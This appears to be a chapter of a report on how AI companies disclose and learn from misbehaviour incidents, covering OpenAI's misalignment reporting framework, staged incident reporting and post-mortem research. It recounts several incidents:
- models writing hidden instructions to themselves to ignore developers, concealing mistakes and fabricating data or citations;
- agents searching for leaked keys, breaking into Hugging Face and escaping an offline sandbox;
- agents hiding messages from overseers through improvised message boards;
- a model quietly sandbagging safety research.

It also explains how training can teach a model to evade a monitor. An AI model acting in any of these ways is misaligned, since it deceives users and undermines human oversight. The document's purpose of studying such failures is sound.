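### OpenAI's voluntary reports

OpenAI began filling part of this gap after Reuters reported in early September 2026 that company officials had known about the German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company explained that the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

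On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. That definition does not require harm, so the framework can cover a near miss that the law does not cover.

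Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then look at what happened, what is still unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and they decide whether to publish. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
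| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally involving third parties | No fixed date |

The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible, much sooner than the framework would now require. OpenAI can issue an early notice in such cases, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can hold back the details.

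Several of the first six reports concern models that hid things. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it uses to continue long tasks, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Another model searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for leaked access keys, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones.

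In the remaining reports, models moved information where it did not belong. Agents in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. Others were told to use only local files but put a workbook on a public website so that fellow agents could fetch it. In October 2025, when a model could not find a source it needed, it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite the file, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* recounts.

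Other developers can learn from each of these cases what to look for in their own logs. The case of the file-citing model, for example, shows that a link in an AI's answer can lead to a page the AI itself put there.

The October case took about 11 months to reach the public, although OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the last six months. Both could be true if employees noticed the October upload only later. A target of six business days helps only once someone has noticed and flagged the behaviour.

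Under the framework, OpenAI's own staff decide whether a case deserves a report, which track it goes on and what the report contains. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, which has the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. Companies rarely identify specific AI incidents in their securities filings, so outsiders have reason to want a check on these choices. OpenAI could easily provide one by publishing how many cases employees flag each quarter and how many it decides not to disclose.

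The reports also can't show how common such behaviour is, as OpenAI itself warned. Twenty-seven bad summaries would be alarming among 100, but much less so among ten million. A rise in reports could mean that models are behaving badly more often, or that employees are getting better at noticing it.

OpenAI wrote that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for these disclosures. Its competitors have also described misbehaviour, but mostly when it suited them or after the public had noticed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Google revealed in a safety account of Gemini 4 Argon that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, and xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts after millions of people could have read them.

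### Should a company report early or wait?

A company that reports early may name the wrong cause. Its engineers may then repair the wrong part, and many readers will never see the correction. Anthropic's engineers made this kind of mistake in August 2025, when they repaired what they thought was the root cause and exposed a deeper fault.

Waiting has drawbacks too, as Claude Code's customers found in 2026. Other developers may have the same flaw and not know it. A delay also gives managers and lawyers time to agree on a flattering version, while logs kept for only 30 days are deleted.

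Most of the risk in reporting a failure early comes from explaining its cause before the company knows it. Within days, a company can usually say what it saw and when, who may be affected, and what those people should do, but it seldom knows why the failure happened. Regulators therefore often ask for reports in stages, starting with these facts and covering the causes later.

Under the EU code, a company's initial report must cover the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, but it can leave out the root cause analysis. If anything else is still unknown, the company must say so. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version with the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. For a cyberattack that took 90 days to resolve, the company would send regulators the first report by day 5, updates by days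 33, 61 and 89, and the final report by day 150.

The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), also separates the stages. Early reports give preliminary conclusions and list the investigations still to come, and the box for possible root causes is only for the final report. The form for general-purpose models seems less clear, although act legal expected it to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, a regulator could mistake a first guess for a conclusion.

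The NTSB's reports on the Tempe crash show why reporting in stages helps. In its preliminary report, about two months after the crash, the NTSB named no cause and recorded the operator's statement that she had been watching the driving system's display. By the final report, a year and a half later, investigators had established that she had been streaming a television show. Because they had presented her account only as her statement, they could correct it without withdrawing a finding.

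Staged reports work only if each one is honest, and Cruise's two early reports to NHTSA both omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Under the EU code, a company can also influence the timing of its final report, because an incident counts as resolved only when the company has adopted measures to correct it. Until then, it must send updates every four weeks.

OpenAI's slowest track has no such updates. The company may publish an early notice about a serious case, but it has set no deadline for updating it. If OpenAI promised to update the notice every four weeks and keep the earlier versions online, readers could see which explanations it had considered and dropped.

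## Do post-mortems prevent the next failure?

Reporting a failure helps only if somebody changes something as a result and the change works. Most of the research on whether people and organisations do better after a failure comes from fields such as medicine, aviation and spaceflight.

The most encouraging results concern debriefs, short discussions in which people go over a specific event to learn from it. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples covering 2,136 individuals and teams. The average debrief took about 18 minutes. After debriefing, people performed 0.67 standard deviations better than a comparison group or than they had before. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which corresponds to a rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not to 25% fewer mistakes.

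Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and the studies mostly measured performance soon after the debrief. The six samples from real work showed a somewhat smaller effect, of 0.56. Debriefs with an impartial facilitator had about three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples were in the latter group. These results are a good reason for an AI company's engineers to talk through an outage together, but they are weaker evidence that doing so will prevent the next outage, which may have quite different causes.

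### Do organisations learn from their own failures?

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch rockets. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, it covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had already had a failure were less likely to fail on later launches than those that had not. A year later, they still kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

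Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. The next year the same problem destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. That time investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

Estimates of learning may be too high. Researchers often make them by calculating how the chance of failure depends on the number of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of earlier results, and the results nearly always indicated learning.

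The error comes from how the counts grow. Between failures, the number of past successes rises while the number of past failures stays the same, and each run of successes ends in a failure. The method therefore links more successes with a higher risk of failure. Each failure raises the failure count by one, usually just before another long run of successes, so past failures seem to protect against future ones.

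Bennett and Snyder then looked at US liver transplants. Using the usual method, they again found apparent learning, but only about half as much as in random data. With a better method, they found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, slightly more likely to die as well. Bennett and Snyder stress that this does not refute the earlier studies, which differ in their details. But they list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a similar method, so its 89% figure for lessons retained should not be expected to hold for AI companies.

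Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied which failures airlines learn the most from. They sorted the causes of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines into 23 categories. Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes later had fewer events. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. Bennett and Snyder's criticism applies less to this result, because the result is based on the variety of causes rather than a running total of failures. It is still a correlation, so some other difference between the airlines may explain it.

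An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among failures could help. Within a year, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. Each failure looked like one person's mistake. When the airline compared them, it realised that its pressure for on-time departures had contributed to both.

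The benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with more complex fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines' experience and from better technology. A large AI developer, with many models and products, is more like an airline with a complex fleet. If the pattern holds for AI, such developers could gain more from reading each other's post-mortems than from writing their own.

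AI companies also face some difficulties that rocket makers don't. A rocket explosion is obvious at once, but a chatbot can give bad advice for months before anyone complains. Developers replace their models so often that knowledge of one model's weaknesses may soon be out of date. But an AI company can save the input that caused a failure and test every new model on it, whereas a space agency can't rerun a rocket crash. A software fix also reaches every user, while a hospital has to train each new nurse.

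### Why do hospitals repeat their mistakes?

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. The hospital's investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, improved its documentation, ran a training programme and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one that the surgeon had chosen.

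All of these measures depended on people being more careful, and none made it physically harder to use the wrong lens. A scanner that kept the packet locked until the lens matched the patient's record might have done so.

Peerally and colleagues give several reasons why such investigations disappoint. Hospitals usually rely on local staff instead of trained accident investigators. These teams may stop at a cause that suits everyone, leaving out any that the hospital can't or won't address. Managers can come to see the finished report as the goal. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommended actions.

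Patient-safety specialists rank these actions by strength. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy* (2019) gives the example of a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. Retraining the nurses would be a weaker action, because it relies on their memory. Having extra staff help patients who are likely to fall would be an intermediate action, and providing a shower chair with straps that prevent sliding would be a stronger one. The institute recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for each cause, because weaker ones are unlikely to be enough alone.

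The ranking is plausible, but Peerally and colleagues listed such hierarchies among the ideas that still needed evaluation. Hospitals also find the stronger actions harder to carry out. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 corrective actions at one teaching hospital and found that 57% were weak and 10% strong. The hospital completed 82 of the 84 weak actions but only 11 of the 15 strong ones. A manager who judged plans by the share of actions completed would therefore favour weak plans.

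### How strong are the AI companies' promises?

The ranking was made for hospitals, so applying it to software takes some judgement. This is one way to sort the main actions in the three company post-mortems:

| Strength | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | None | Replace the faulty shortcut for finding likely tokens with an exact calculation | None |
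| Intermediate | Test for sycophancy before launch, improve other evaluations, and let volunteers try some models early | Use more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on live systems, and check automatically for out-of-place characters | Test every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version |
| Weaker | Let behaviour problems block a launch, and give testers' impressions more weight | None | Write guidance on limiting a change to the model it is meant for |

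The exact calculation is the best repair in the table because Anthropic stopped using the operation that had gone wrong, so nobody has to remember to check it. The new calculation is slightly less efficient, which the company accepted.

Most of the other promises are for more testing. Tests don't depend on anyone's attention or memory, but they can detect only the problems they measure, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o.

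OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. It ranks as weak because it depends on people applying it, often when their colleagues are eager to launch. OpenAI could strengthen it with software that prevents a model's release until a named tester has approved its behaviour. A tester could still approve a bad model, but managers could no longer launch one by ignoring the tester's doubts.

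### Did Anthropic's new evaluations work?

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems. Seven months later, it reported that neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code had at first reproduced the decline users were complaining about. In both post-mortems, the company wrote that early complaints had been hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

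Anthropic may still have kept its promise. The 2025 bugs were in the servers that run Claude, while the 2026 problems were in Claude Code. An evaluation that sent questions straight to the model would have bypassed all three 2026 changes and correctly shown no problem. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its servers were unaffected, and its work after the 2025 bugs may have helped. Outsiders would not know if the new evaluations had prevented other server problems.

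Better evaluations would also have helped with only some of the 2026 changes. Anthropic cut reasoning effort knowing that quality would fall slightly, and few tests would have included the hour-long pause that triggered the forgetfulness bug.

Testing failed most clearly with the limits on the length of Claude's answers. Anthropic would probably have found the 3% drop before its customers did if it had run the broader evaluations before the release, not just during its investigation.

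Anthropic started investigating sooner the second time, in early March 2026, within days of cutting reasoning effort. In 2025 it took most of August to open an investigation. But the repairs were no faster. About six weeks passed between the first bug and the last fix in 2025, and nearly seven between the first harmful change and the last reversal in 2026.

Like the airline executive's two accidents, the post-mortems have more in common than either one shows alone. In both cases, Anthropic was testing something different from what its customers were using. Its promise to run evaluations on live systems addressed this problem for the servers but not for Claude Code. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the public version of Claude Code, but that may not be enough, because the forgetfulness bug was hard to spot there too.

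### Did OpenAI keep its promise to block launches?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, though the public doesn't know which ones.

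OpenAI had a reason to release the model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI still cancelled the launch because of the model's behaviour, as it had promised.

But the Astra decision was easier than the one OpenAI had faced with GPT-4o. Formal evaluations had found Astra's problems, whereas in 2025 the only warning had come from testers who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI promised to block a launch on that kind of evidence too, but the Astra case doesn't show whether it would.

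OpenAI was also under heavy pressure by September 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Altman had joined calls for slower AI development. The company might have shelved the model even without the promise. To judge the promise, outsiders would also need to know how often OpenAI has launched models over its staff's objections.

A rule about launches also can't stop a problem that nobody finds before the launch. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, did worse work on safety research without telling users. If staff discovered this only after the launch, the rule could not have helped.

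### Turning failures into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more direct way to learn from failures. The company had given some employees access to one of its models, which could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not revealed. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had given up.

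OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of judging each action separately, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, which is stronger than a warning that someone might ignore, although the user can still tell the model to continue.

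OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions it caught. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, the replay was a fairly easy test because the safeguards were built with hindsight. A harder test would be to build the safeguards from one month's failures and try them on the next month's. Even if the safeguards caught every one of 20 new failures, they could miss up to about 14% of similar ones.

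A fix in one part of a company may not protect the rest. OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. By then it had been using the new safeguards with the long-running model for several weeks, but they had not stopped the agents in its separate cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI did find its next problem faster. On September 20, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In the spring and early summer, its agents had used their message boards for weeks before its leaders understood what was happening. But the isolation had failed again, less than a month after OpenAI promised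 to tighten it. The company then paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more precautions. The pause removed the hazard temporarily, but a company that sells AI agents can't keep them paused for long.

### When a fix hides the problem

Some repairs remove the symptom of a problem but leave its cause. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround hid a deeper fault for eight months. When OpenAI erased its agents' first message board in July 2026, the agents built another within two days.

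Training can also hide a problem, as it did when Google accidentally penalised Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 out of 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 80 of them. Engineers train the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, and the number of flagged runs falls by 75%, to 20. If the monitor still catches 80% of violations, the model now breaks the rule in 25 runs, and the training has worked well. But the model may instead have learned to break the rule in ways the monitor misses, and could still be breaking it in 100 runs, with the monitor catching only 20.

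Engineers can tell these cases apart with a second check that played no part in the training, such as people reading a random sample of runs. They would need a large sample, because even 100 violations in 10,000 runs is only 1%. In 300 runs, they should expect to find about three violations if the training only hid the problem, and probably one or none if it worked.

It also helps to test whether the same cause can still produce a different failure. Suppose the building firm responds to its £18,200 loss by blocking emails that mention new bank details. It could then send its agent a fake invoice with a different account number and no mention of a change. If the agent updates the supplier register and pays the invoice, the filter blocks one kind of email, but the agent still trusts account numbers that nobody has confirmed.
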